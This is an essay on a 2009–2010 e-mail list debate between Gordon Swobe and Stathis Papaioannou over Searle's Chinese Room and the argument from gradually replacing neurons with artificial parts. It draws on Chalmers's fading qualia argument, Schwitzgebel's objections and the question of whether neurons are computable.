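# Gordon Swobe and Stathis Papaioannou on replacing neurons with artificial parts

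## The dispute and the ideas behind it

In December 2009 and January 2010, Gordon Swobe and Stathis Papaioannou argued on extropy-chat, a public e-mail discussion list, about whether running a computer program could ever amount to understanding something. Swobe defended the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), who held that it could not. Papaioannou disagreed, and argued his case by asking what would happen to a person whose neurons were replaced, one at a time, by artificial parts that did the same job. He answered that the person's experience would go on as before. Swobe at first replied that such parts would not behave normally. The two men returned to the subject in 2013.

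The list came out of the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Bell formed in 1990 to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The institute started its first e-mail list in 1991, according to the Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information*. Its president, Vita-More (2006), in *Extropy Institute's Future*, announced that the board had voted to close it, but extropy-chat carried on. This was a hard audience for Searle. Many extropians hoped to live indefinitely, some of them by "uploading", that is, by having a computer run a model of their brain. If Searle is right, the upload might talk exactly like the dead person and understand nothing. Papaioannou was wary of the cruder versions of this hope. A map of the connections between neurons would not be enough, wrote Papaioannou (2009), in *Wernicke's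 aphasia and the CRA*, and a proper model might have to go down to the molecules. ("CRA" is short for Searle's Chinese Room argument.)

### The Chinese Room

Searle aimed the argument at some people's claim that programs like those of Roger Schank's group at Yale understood stories. The programs answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story didn't state. For example, a story might say that a man ordered a hamburger, it arrived burned to a crisp, and he stormed out without paying. A human reader knows that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could give answers of that kind too. Searle (1980) tested the claim in *Minds, brains, and programs* by imagining himself in the computer's place.

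John Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call a script, a story and questions. The second batch comes with English rules for matching it to the first, and the third comes with more rules, which tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response. The people outside call the rules the program and the characters he hands back the answers. He identifies the characters only by their shapes, which is all that "formal" means here. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones.

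Searle argues that he has everything a computer gets from the program and still does not understand Chinese. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces this to three steps. If a suitable program is enough for understanding, then there is a program for Chinese that would make anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So a program is not enough for understanding.

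The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man understands nothing, but they attribute the understanding to the whole system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese for "hamburger". The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think this answer fails because the result would be more like two persons in one head, and the one who knows Chinese would not be Searle. Searle seems to assume that any understanding produced inside a man must be that man's own, and he gives little reason for this beyond finding the alternative absurd.

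Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding. By 2010 he was describing its conclusion as one about consciousness as well, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this. Someone could hold that a program might understand without experiencing anything, but Swobe and Papaioannou mostly treated understanding and consciousness as a single question.

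### Strong AI, functionalism and computationalism

Searle called his target "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and that its program thereby explains human thought. He contrasted it with "weak AI", on which the computer is only a powerful tool for studying the mind, and said he had no objection to that. "Weak AI" has since acquired a looser meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the view that computers merely simulate thought. This is closer to the usage of the two correspondents, who took it to mean that a computer could reproduce what a brain does, whether or not it was conscious. Searle accepted much of this too. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he wrote that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain in the same sense in which it can simulate the weather.

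Strong AI rests on a more general theory, functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, what other states it leads to and what behaviour it produces. A doorstop is anything that holds a door, whatever it is made of, and functionalists think of pain in the same way. The theory is attractive because it allows that a creature from another planet, with no neurons, could be in pain. Critics used the same feature to argue against it. Block imagined in 1978 that every citizen of China has a list of numbers to call whenever their own telephone rings, with the lists drawn up so that the calls follow the pattern of firing neurons in a brain in pain. A functionalist seems bound to say that the population as a whole is then in pain, even if no individual is.

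Computationalism is the narrower theory that the relevant job is a computation, so that the right program, when run, has a mind. Computationalism can be false while functionalism is true, and much of the exchange depends on this distinction. If neurons rely on some physical process that no step-by-step procedure can work out, then no digital computer can do what a neuron does, and computationalism is false. Functionalism could still be true, because functionalists claim only that whatever does the same job has the same mental states, not that a digital computer can do the job. Papaioannou (2009), in *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, illustrated this with a "hypercomputer", a hypothetical device able to calculate what ordinary computers cannot. In Papaioannou's view, consciousness would follow if engineers could build one into artificial neurons so that these behaved like natural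 ones, and an uncomputable brain would be "a fatal blow for computationalism but not for functionalism".

So Papaioannou had two claims to defend, and could lose one and keep the other. Swobe's initial case was mostly against the narrower one.

### Swobe's starting position

On 20 December 2009 Swobe (2009), in *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, sent Papaioannou a long passage from Searle's 1980 paper with a one-line introduction. In the passage, Searle answers what he called the brain simulator reply. Schank's programs used scripts about restaurants, and nobody supposes that a brain works quite like that. The reply concerns a program that instead reproduces the actual sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. According to the reply, if the speaker understands the story, it is hard to see how the computer could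 fail to, because both would be going through the same steps at the level of the synapses, the junctions between neurons.

Searle first said this was an odd proposal from a believer in strong AI. He had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, so one could study the mind without doing neurophysiology. He then changed the room so that the man operates a set of water pipes, with a valve at each connection. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and shut. After all the right "firings", the answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also rejected the idea that they understand it together, because the man could memorise the arrangement of the pipes and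 do all the firings in his imagination.

Searle argues that the brain simulator simulates "the wrong things about the brain", because it captures the brain's formal properties and leaves out its causal ones. Formal properties are those a process keeps when it is carried out in a different material, such as which unit fires after which, and under what conditions. The pipes have all of these. Causal properties are the brain's powers to bring things about, above all its power to produce intentional states, which are states about something, such as a thought about a hamburger. Searle thinks a program fails to produce understanding in roughly the way that an accurate drawing of an electric heater fails to produce warmth, even though it shows the heater's layout.

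This did not commit Searle, or Swobe, to saying that only flesh can think. Searle wrote that brains are machines, and that any other machine with causal powers equal to the brain's could think too. But he did not say which powers these are. He identifies them only by what they produce, intentional states, so an engineer would not know what to look for in an artificial neuron. This also weakens the pipes as evidence. Pipes and valves have causal powers too, so the example separates form from the *relevant* powers only for someone who already agrees that the pipes understand nothing. In the first version, Searle could report from the inside that he understood no Chinese. With the pipes, as noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument relies on a general feeling that waterworks do not understand things. No single neuron understands English either, and the philosophers Paul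 and Patricia Churchland, who agreed with Searle that the original room understands nothing, thought such feelings a poor guide to a system as complex as a brain.

Two days later, under the same subject line, Swobe addressed the complaint that Searle assumes what he sets out to prove, and stated the argument in its shortest form. "Syntax" here means handling symbols by their form, and "semantics" means what the symbols mean.

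- P1: programs are formal, or syntactic.
- P2: minds have contents, or semantics.
- P3: syntax neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
- C1: programs neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

Swobe defended the argument by saying that no premise contains the conclusion. P2 and P3 do not mention programs, and P1 does not say that programs are *only* formal. Something besides syntax might in principle give a program a mind. As a joking example, Swobe offered the premise that Zeus so loved the extropians that he gave programs semantics. If this premise is added to P1, P2 and P3, the opposite conclusion follows.

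Swobe's joke weakens the argument more than he intended. If all three premises can be true while programs have minds by the favour of Zeus, then the premises do not establish C1. Searle's wording avoids this problem because he claims only that no program "by itself" is sufficient for thinking. Read that way, the argument is valid, and whether it succeeds depends on P3.

About an hour later, Papaioannou challenged P3, suggesting that syntax may suffice for semantics. "All my brain does is manipulate information", Papaioannou wrote, "and yet I feel that I understand things". Papaioannou added that people had once wrongly thought it axiomatic that matter could not understand. This is a fair warning about axioms, but it was not going to persuade Swobe. Searle denies that the brain only manipulates information, and he bases P3 on the Chinese Room argument rather than simply asserting it.

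They had the same difficulty over what it means to understand a single word. The thread was named after the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to mean anything. Papaioannou suggested that learning the meaning of "dog" consists of associating the word's sound or shape with the image of a dog. Swobe answered, in a passage that Papaioannou quoted on 24 December, that a person and a computer both make the association, "but only you know about it". Papaioannou thought that consciously making the association was the same as knowing the meaning.

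Papaioannou then used Searle's own distinction against him. He argued that the program in a computer is a pattern its builder reads into the machine, much as people read animals into the stars, while the electrical activity is physically there. If the right physical activity can give rise to a mind, he saw no reason why the activity in a running computer could not. This objection is better than the one about axioms because it accepts that causal properties are what matter, but it does not show that a computer has the right ones. Papaioannou tried to settle that with his neuron replacement argument, without first agreeing on what the right ones are.

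### The course of the exchange

The main messages fall under a handful of subject lines.

- 12 December 2009, *Wernicke's aphasia and the CRA*. Papaioannou defends the replacement argument against another member, The Avantguardian. (Wernicke's aphasia is a loss of language comprehension, traditionally linked to damage in one region of the brain.) The message quotes an earlier statement of the argument, so the discussion was already under way.
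- 20 December 2009 to 6 January 2010, *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*. Swobe posts the water pipes and then the premises. Papaioannou replies on 22, 24 and 28 December, and by the last of these the subject is whether the artificial neurons could work at all. On 6 January Papaioannou (2010) produces a passage from a 1992 book in which Searle himself discusses replacing a brain with silicon.
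- 18 to 23 January 2010, on digital simulation. Swobe (2010), in *digital simulations, descriptions and copies*, argues that a simulated brain is no more a brain than a simulated apple is food. Eric Messick, another member, replies twice: Messick (2010), in *The digital nature of brains*, on 22 January and Messick (2010), in *The digital nature of thermostats*, the next day.
- April and May 2013, *Digital Consciousness*. Swobe greets Papaioannou as an "old friend" and recalls discussing all this "some 4-5 years ago" (it was a little over three), in a message that Papaioannou (2013), in *Digital Consciousness*, quotes and answers on 25 April. On 6 May Leitl (2013), in *Digital Consciousness*, quotes a further statement of Swobe's about simulating the brain.

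This report draws on six messages by Papaioannou (four from December 2009, one from January 2010 and one from April 2013) but only three by Swobe (20 and 22 December 2009 and 18 January 2010). Much of the rest of Swobe's case, including nearly everything about artificial neurons, comes from passages that Papaioannou quoted to answer them. These quotations are often long and appear to keep Swobe's wording, but Papaioannou chose where they begin and end.

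## Papaioannou's argument from replacing neurons one at a time

Papaioannou did not claim to have invented the replacement argument. On 12 December 2009 Papaioannou relied on a paper by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers for the claim that Searle was wrong about such cases. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, cited discussions of the idea going back to 1980. The following version of Papaioannou's argument combines the messages of 12 and 24 December.

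1. Engineers could build an artificial part that gives the surrounding neurons the same outputs as the natural tissue would, whenever it receives the same inputs.
2. If a surgeon puts in such a part, the remaining neurons respond as they would have done anyway.
3. The person therefore speaks and moves as before, however many neurons the surgeon replaces.
4. Suppose that the part does this job but contributes no experience. The person then lacks something as large as sight or the understanding of language, and neither they nor anyone else can tell.
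5. That is absurd.
6. So the part contributes whatever experience the natural tissue did.

Swobe first objected to step 1. The rest of the argument is easier to judge if we grant that step for now.

### Why behaviour stays the same

The Avantguardian objected that neurons are not interchangeable, citing a magazine article about an experiment with quail and chicken neurons. If a surgeon replaced Papaioannou's neurons with Swobe's, the result might be "Gordon-esque". Papaioannou agreed with most of this. He said that quail neurons were apparently not functionally equivalent to chicken neurons, and that one person's might not be equivalent to another's. An artificial neuron has to match the particular neuron it replaces.

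A new part is "functionally identical" to the tissue that the surgeon removes if, for any sequence of incoming signals, it sends out the sequence that the old tissue would have sent, with the same timing. It must match responses to whole sequences because a neuron's response depends partly on what has happened to it before. The signals that cross the boundary between the part and the surrounding tissue are mostly electrical pulses and chemical transmitters, but anything by which one side affects the other counts. The part's internal workings don't matter. Chalmers imagines a silicon chip with tiny converters that turn electrical signals and ions into digital form for the chip, then turn its output back into electrical signals and ions.

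Papaioannou thought it followed necessarily that behaviour would be unchanged. One can show this by induction over very short time steps, comparing two copies of a brain in identical surroundings, one with the natural tissue and one with the artificial part.

- At the start, the remaining neurons are in the same state in both brains, because the surgeon has not touched them. The artificial part starts in a state that matches the natural tissue.
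- Suppose that the remaining neurons have done the same things in both brains up to some moment. They have then sent the same signals across the boundary, so the artificial part sends back what the natural tissue sends back. The two bodies have also moved in the same way, so their eyes and ears deliver the same signals. With the same state and the same inputs, the remaining neurons do the same thing at the next step too.

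The two brains therefore never diverge, and they send the same commands to the muscles. If neurons behave partly at random, one can replace "the same state" with "the same probabilities", and the person still does only what they might have done anyway.

The surgeon can then replace another neuron in the altered brain, and continue until none of the roughly hundred billion original neurons is left. Chalmers adds that once two neighbouring neurons are chips, engineers can connect them digitally and remove the converters between them. By the end, no biochemical process plays an essential role in the brain.

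### The artificial Wernicke's area

On 24 December Papaioannou applied the argument to Wernicke's area, the region traditionally linked to understanding language. Swobe had suggested that a patient with program-driven neurons might become "somewhat dim" without losing touch with reality altogether. Papaioannou thought this missed the point, which was to look at the neurons the surgeon leaves alone. He proposed making the artificial Wernicke's area as robotic and mindless as possible, requiring only that it "masquerade as normal" for the tissue around it. The patient could then read a sentence, comment on it, and paint a picture or write a poem about it. They would also have the appropriate feelings about the sentence and believe they had understood it. If the patient were dim in any way they could mention or act on, some remaining neuron would have to fire differently, and the induction rules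 that out.

Most of this patient's brain is still natural, so if the artificial part contributes no understanding, the patient is only a partial philosophical zombie. This is more awkward for Swobe than a complete zombie would be, because the patient still has a point of view from which something could seem to be missing, and nothing does.

Papaioannou asked how Swobe knew that he was not himself "aphasic or blind without realising it". He also asked what use true language would be if it made "no objective or subjective difference" to anyone. Papaioannou assumes too much by including "or subjective", because losing all understanding of language would be a subjective difference even if the patient couldn't detect it.

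Swobe could also answer the question about himself by saying that people with ordinary brains can usually tell whether they understand a sentence, and that he had an ordinary brain. Feeling sure that he understood would not be enough, as Papaioannou may already have seen. Peaty (2007), in *Re: Asifism*, quoted a correspondent called "SP", probably Papaioannou, who felt absolutely sure of not being a partial zombie, "but then I would think that, wouldn't I?"

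### From behaviour to experience

The induction is about signals, so it proves only that the patient behaves normally. To conclude that the patient's experience is also normal, Papaioannou needs the premise that people in this condition would notice if a large part of their experience were missing. Chalmers states this premise more carefully. He accepts that some people, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, are badly wrong about their own experience, but the processes that form beliefs are damaged in those patients. He claims that "no rational system whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired can be so mistaken".

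Chalmers illustrates this with Joe, who is watching a basketball game partway through the replacement. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about a noise that he hears as a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache that he feels as the mildest twinge. When people fall asleep, their experience also fades, but their functioning changes with it, and they don't normally insist that they are wide awake. Joe reasons as well as he ever did, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes Joe's experience has not faded at all.

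Chalmers calls this the fading qualia argument. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. He grants that fading qualia are logically possible, and argues only that they are very unlikely to occur under the actual laws of nature. Papaioannou wrote that Chalmers had shown Searle's view to be impossible, but Chalmers said that he had no conclusive proof, and that an opponent could keep rejecting his conclusion by accepting unwelcome consequences.

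Joe still has some of his neurons, so Chalmers needs another step to reach a person who has none. The premise about noticing does not apply to a complete zombie because, as Chalmers says, "there is nobody in there to be wrong". He therefore supposes that the fully silicon brain has no experience, and asks how the experience disappeared as the neurons were replaced. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron ended a rich field of experience. An experimenter could then turn the experience on and off by swapping that neuron for a chip and back, or perhaps by changing a few molecules inside it. Chalmers thinks this would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any found elsewhere. If the experience faded, somebody like Joe must exist partway through the replacement. Chalmers rejects both possibilities and concludes that the silicon brain is conscious.

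Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, avoids this conclusion by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity is holistic in a particular way. Holism could also be a problem for Papaioannou's example. He said that all of the patient's thoughts, except those originating in Wernicke's area, would be exactly the same. The induction shows that the untouched neurons *fire* in the same way, but the experience that goes with their firing might still change if it depends partly on what the rest of the brain is made of.

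Papaioannou also claimed that the new brain would have "the same consciousness", which is more than the fading qualia argument can establish. A silicon brain might have vivid experiences but see blue where the natural brain saw red. Chalmers argues against this separately, with what he calls dancing qualia. If red turns into blue over the whole series of replacements, somewhere in the series there are two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts and have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines giving one of these brains a backup circuit, copied from the part of the other brain that differs, and a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue without their noticing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case, but he again relies on the premise that a person would notice such a change.

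### Searle's blind patient

By January 2010 Swobe doubted that Searle had considered a case exactly like theirs. On 6 January Papaioannou answered with a passage from Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) in which doctors gradually implant silicon chips in a patient's brain, and the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they are going totally blind, but hears their own voice, out of their control, saying "I see a red object in front of me." In the end the patient has no experience left but still behaves normally.

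Papaioannou objected that this could happen only if the patient were "doing his thinking with something other than his brain". If the chips are functionally identical to the neurons they replaced, the remaining neurons behave just as they would in someone who sees a red object and calmly says so. The patient's horror is a new thought, but no neuron is firing differently because of it. Searle held that the brain does the thinking, not an immaterial soul, so he can't attribute the horror to anything outside the brain. Chalmers had made the same objection in 1995, saying that there was "simply no room in the system" for new beliefs. If a spectator stops enjoying a basketball game and starts to feel trapped in a horror film, their brain ought to be working differently.

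But Searle did not say this would happen. Papaioannou wrote that Searle "believes that consciousness will become decoupled from behaviour", whereas in the book Searle lists the blind patient's case as one of three possibilities. He starts with a patient whose failing sight the chips restore, and then imagines the doctors replacing the rest of the brain.

- The patient's mental life might go on as before.
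- The patient's experience might shrink to nothing while their behaviour stays normal, as in the passage that Papaioannou quoted.
- The patient's mental life might go on as before while their body becomes paralysed, so that they hear the doctors pronounce them brain dead and cannot object.

Searle says only that we can't exclude the blind patient's case "on any a priori grounds", that is, by reasoning alone. He uses the cases to argue that consciousness and behaviour are separable in principle. He makes only one prediction, that mental life would not simply go on as before, because he thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons.

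Papaioannou may not have seen these pages. His quotation begins just after Searle introduces "a second possibility", and it has "the thought-experiment" where the book has "this thought experiment". Both details match the quotation in Chalmers's paper, so Papaioannou probably copied it from there.

His reading was wrong as a report of what Searle asserted, but it was a reasonable guess at where Searle's views lead. If silicon can't do everything that neurons do, and we stipulate that the chips keep behaviour normal anyway, loss of experience is the only one of the three outcomes that remains possible. A more important difference is that Searle supposes that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system, but doesn't say that each chip copies the neuron it replaces or that the remaining neurons carry on as before. Those neurons might be producing panic while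 the chips operate the voice without them, in which case the patient is thinking with what is left of the brain. Papaioannou's objection defeats the story of the trapped patient if the artificial neurons are functionally identical to the originals, which was the case he was discussing with Swobe, but it is less clear that Searle was describing that case.

Searle and Chalmers argued about noticing in the *New York Review of Books* in 1997. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, Searle (1997) said that the fading qualia argument begs the question. In the letters that followed, published as *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle 1997), Searle said that Chalmers was using "notice" to mean noticing *behaviour* and was assuming that conscious noticing must match it. In a further reply on his website, Chalmers said that he had argued for the match. Without it, he said, a bizarre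 and arbitrary law would have to connect physical states with what people believe, so that the same organisation would produce contentment in neurons and horror in silicon. This is a good answer to the story of a patient who notices the loss and can't say so, but it does not deal with a patient who fails to notice.

### The audience problem

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks we should expect a failure to notice. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, made this point about dancing qualia. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, later described an "audience problem" in Schneider's Chip Test, in which a person has parts of their brain replaced with chips and checks whether any experience has disappeared. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *An Objection to Chalmers's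 Fading Qualia Argument*, applied the same objection to Chalmers.

Chalmers is trying to persuade people who suspect that a silicon brain could say all the right things and experience nothing. Swobe was one of them. These people do not trust a silicon brain's report of vivid experiences, or they would not need the argument. A brain with one natural neuron left is almost the same and gives the same report, so they have little reason to trust that report either. They can extend their distrust back along the series, just as someone who starts from the natural brain can extend trust forward. Schwitzgebel (2024), in a new post under the same title, says that the situation is symmetrical and that Chalmers needs a reason to extend the trust rather than the distrust.

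Schwitzgebel also explains how the mistake could arise. Suppose, as a simplified model of introspection, that one module in the brain checks for an experience of red by querying the visual areas. If surgeons replace those areas with functionally identical silicon, the module receives the same response whether or not there is any experience of red. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green, which would lead even a person with excellent eyesight to say that the tree is green.

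Papaioannou's example is open to this objection because he required the artificial part to masquerade as normal. If the part succeeds, the rest of the brain will believe it understands language whether or not it does, so the belief isn't evidence of understanding. Chalmers's point that Joe is fully rational doesn't help much, since Joe could be reasoning well from misleading signals.

I think the best functionalist answer is that the same doubt applies to everyone, because ordinary introspection also depends on signals between parts of the brain. A commenter on *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Mogensen's paper, argues that introspection is sensitive only to functional details that biological and simulated brains share. It therefore gives a biological brain no better reason to believe in its own consciousness than it gives a simulated one.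 If the patient's belief is worthless as evidence, Swobe's belief that he understood English seems to be worthless too.

A sceptic can reply that eyesight is still useful even though a device can fool it. Similarly, understanding may cause the belief that one understands in a natural brain, even if a chip causes that belief in some other way in the altered brain. But the sceptic then needs a reason to think the chip is misleading. The person can't find one by introspecting, because they would reach the same conclusion whether or not the chip was misleading. A theory of which properties of neurons produce experience might provide one, but Searle did not have such a theory.

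Schwitzgebel does not reject Chalmers's conclusion. He thinks it would be more elegant to treat natural, mixed and silicon brains alike, and he argues elsewhere that humans are unlikely to happen to be among the few intelligent species made of the right material for consciousness. But he objects that the argument gives people who already suspect nature is inelegant here no reason to change their minds. So Swobe could have accepted the whole induction and still denied that the patient understood anything.

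## Swobe's replies and the question of whether the parts could work

Swobe eventually denied the first step of Papaioannou's argument, that engineers could build an artificial part that does a neuron's job, though he tried a milder reply first. The two men called a natural neuron a "b-neuron" and an artificial one whose behaviour comes from a program a "p-neuron". Swobe decided that p-neurons would not work properly.

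### Dimming by degrees

In a passage that Papaioannou quoted on 24 December, Swobe proposed a different series of replacements. Engineers keep a neuron natural except for its nucleus, which runs on a program. In the next version they replace only the DNA inside the nucleus. Each version leaves less for programs to do, and the last is a manufactured but ordinary neuron with no program in it. Swobe thought that on Searle's view the person's intentionality would become "increasingly apparent to him" along the way. This was why he suggested that a patient with Papaioannou's cruder neurons might be only "somewhat dim".

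This means Swobe doesn't have to name one neuron, or one molecule, at which understanding disappears. But he did not at first say whether the dimness would show, and he has to address that question to meet Papaioannou's answer about the neurons that the surgeon leaves alone. If the dimness shows, the parts are not functionally identical to what they replaced. If it doesn't, the patient is in the same position as Chalmers's basketball spectator. Within four days Swobe said that the loss would show.

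### The feedback loop

On 27 December Papaioannou supposed that consciousness resides in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. He wrote that engineers would then have to simulate the mitochondria too, or the artificial neurons would not behave normally. Swobe called this a contradiction. He argued that if real processes in the mitochondria produce experience, and experience affects what neurons do, then a program that only simulates those processes leaves out the experience and its effects. He said Papaioannou had "short-circuited the feedback loop between experience and behavior". Swobe added that the thought experiment would make more sense as a test of epiphenomenalism, the view, which Searle rejects, that the brain causes experience but experience has no effect on behaviour.

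Swobe also complained that p-neurons were too speculative to prove anything. He argued that scientists could not explain what happened in George Foreman's brain when Muhammad Ali knocked him out, so nobody knew what an artificial neuron would have to preserve. This complaint is awkward for a defender of Searle, because nobody could build Searle's brain of water pipes either, and Swobe had sent Papaioannou that example eight days earlier. The engineers need to know which signals a neuron sends in response to which inputs, not where consciousness comes from.

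Papaioannou answered the feedback argument by saying that Swobe had "finally understood the problem". He said p-neurons could fail in this way only if neurons do something that no program can compute.

### The surgeon who cannot cure his patient

In January Swobe denied that his position would leave a surgeon unable to "keep the man walking". He supported this with a story, which Papaioannou quoted on 6 January. A patient with a lesion in Wernicke's area has trouble with meaning. The surgeon replaces the damaged b-neurons with p-neurons, expecting them to work exactly as the healthy neurons once did, but the symptoms remain. Further operations only create more problems with meaning. Swobe allowed that the surgeon would no doubt keep the man walking, even if the man ended up "semantically brain-dead".

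This is a reasonable test, since a part that did the job of healthy tissue should restore the patient's language. But Swobe stipulated that the p-neurons fail. Papaioannou asked him to explain why they would not be functionally identical, and the only explanation Swobe had given so far was the feedback loop. The story fits poorly with even that explanation, because if a man with no understanding can walk normally, at least some behaviour does not depend on understanding. Swobe may have meant that walking would survive and conversation would not, but he did not say so.

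### Four claims that seem to conflict

The dispute turns on four claims:

1. A digital computer can work out everything that neurons do.
2. Engineers could therefore, in principle, install p-neurons that are functionally identical to the b-neurons they replace.
3. P-neurons contribute no understanding.
4. Understanding makes a difference to behaviour.

Suppose a surgeon replaces a healthy Wernicke's area with working p-neurons. The patient behaves as before, by the induction over time steps. If p-neurons contribute no understanding, the patient no longer understands language. In that case, understanding seems to make no difference to behaviour after all.

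| | Neurons are computable | Working p-neurons are possible | P-neurons lack understanding | Understanding affects behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swobe | Must reject, according to Papaioannou | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Searle, as Papaioannou reads him | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Has to reject |
| Papaioannou | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Papaioannou bases his reading of Searle on the 1992 passage about the blind patient. Searle says he is not an epiphenomenalist, so Papaioannou is in effect accusing him of holding all four claims at once. Papaioannou himself can accept that understanding affects behaviour because he does not regard understanding as separate from the work the neurons do. On his view, nobody can remove the understanding while the neurons keep doing that work.

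### Weak AI and Church's thesis

Papaioannou argued that if neurons are uncomputable, neither strong nor weak AI is possible. Searle accepts weak AI, so Swobe could not defend him this way. On 6 January Papaioannou added that the Chinese Room and philosophical zombies might turn out to be impossible too. He thought Swobe's position was logically consistent but scientifically unorthodox.

Papaioannou draws this conclusion too quickly. A program might hold a perfect conversation in Chinese without copying anyone's neurons, just as chess programs beat grandmasters without copying theirs. But Swobe's *reason* for thinking that p-neurons would fail does conflict with the Chinese Room. If anything that lacks understanding must behave abnormally, the man in the room should answer abnormally, yet Searle stipulates that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. So Swobe cannot rely on the feedback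 loop and also keep the thought experiment that is supposed to show that programs don't understand.

To show that Searle accepts weak AI, Papaioannou quoted a passage in which Searle says that a computer can simulate the brain, and that this "follows trivially" from Church's thesis. It does not follow, because the thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote. According to the thesis, which the logician Alonzo Church and the mathematician Alan Turing put forward in the 1930s, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can calculate by following a finite list of exact instructions that call for no insight. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, under fixed rules. With enough tape, it can do whatever a digital computer can. Copeland points out in *Turing's O-machines, Searle,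 Penrose and the Brain* that the thesis implies nothing about brains, which might perform operations that no person could carry out by rote.

Searle needs the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can simulate any process with a mathematical description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls this the simulation thesis. It is false if it covers every process one could define. The standard counterexample is the halting function, which is 1 for a Turing machine that eventually stops and 0 for one that runs for ever. The function is exactly defined, but no Turing machine can compute all its values. It is an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions of this kind.

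Searle had no proof that the brain is computable, though he may well be right. He was also claiming less than Papaioannou needed. Searle said that there is "some description of the brain" under which a computer could simulate it, as computers simulate the weather. A weather model can get the general pattern right and still miss next month's storms, but a p-neuron has to send the right signals to neighboring cells in a particular patient, in real time. Someone could therefore accept that Searle's kind of simulation is possible and still doubt that a p-neuron would work.

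### Penrose and uncomputable physics

Papaioannou compared Swobe's position with that of the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose uses theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that mathematicians do not discover truths by following any procedure they could know to be sound. He concludes that the brain does something no computer can simulate, and speculates that a future theory of quantum gravity will explain how. Papaioannou said there was no evidence for this and that most scientists dismissed it, but he credited it with "the merit of consistency". Penrose denies that neurons are computable, so he can consistently hold that programs lack understanding and that understanding affects behaviour. Swobe could have done the same, but he suggested no uncomputable process in these messages. He returned to computability in 2013.

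Papaioannou thought that functionalism survives even if Penrose is right about the physics, because engineers might put a hypercomputer into each artificial neuron. Copeland had already worked out a version of this idea, using a device from Turing's doctoral thesis of 1938. The device, an "O-machine", is a Turing machine with at least one extra basic operation, which supplies the values of a function that no ordinary Turing machine can compute, such as the halting function. Turing called the component that supplies these values an "oracle" and left its workings unspecified, so the description of an O-machine does not mention what it is made of. If the brain is an O-machine, no digital computer can simulate it, but functionalism could still be true.

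Copeland also concludes that the Chinese Room gives no reason to deny understanding to an O-machine. Searle's argument requires the man in the room to carry out every step of the program by hand, and no human clerk can carry out the oracle's step. If Swobe claims that neurons are uncomputable to explain why p-neurons fail, he has no argument from Searle against artificial neurons that contain a hypercomputer.

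Papaioannou's functionalism might still be weakened to something close to what Searle had said about causal powers. Copeland notes that Penrose accepts that his reasoning applies to O-machines almost as well as to Turing machines. If so, adding an oracle of some specified kind to the artificial neurons might not be enough, and the engineers might have to use the exotic physics itself. Papaioannou allowed for this when he suggested that the hypercomputer might be "based on the exotic physics". Functionalism would survive, but only materials with the right physics could support a mind.

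### The same behaviour from a different cause

Swobe reasoned that because experience affects behaviour in a natural brain, behaviour must change if the experience is missing. This is a mistake. A small patch of cells in the heart normally sets off each beat, but when those cells fail, a surgeon can implant an electronic pacemaker and the heart goes on beating. In the same way, experience might help make a b-neuron fire, while a calculation makes the p-neuron in its place fire at the same moment.

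The claim that understanding affects behaviour could mean that understanding is one of the causes of what people with natural brains do, or that nothing without understanding could do the same things. Searle and Swobe need only the first, weaker claim to reject epiphenomenalism. Papaioannou has not shown that Searle contradicts himself, because that claim is compatible with the other three. Neurons could be computable, p-neurons could work but lack understanding, and the program could cause the behaviour that understanding helped to cause before.

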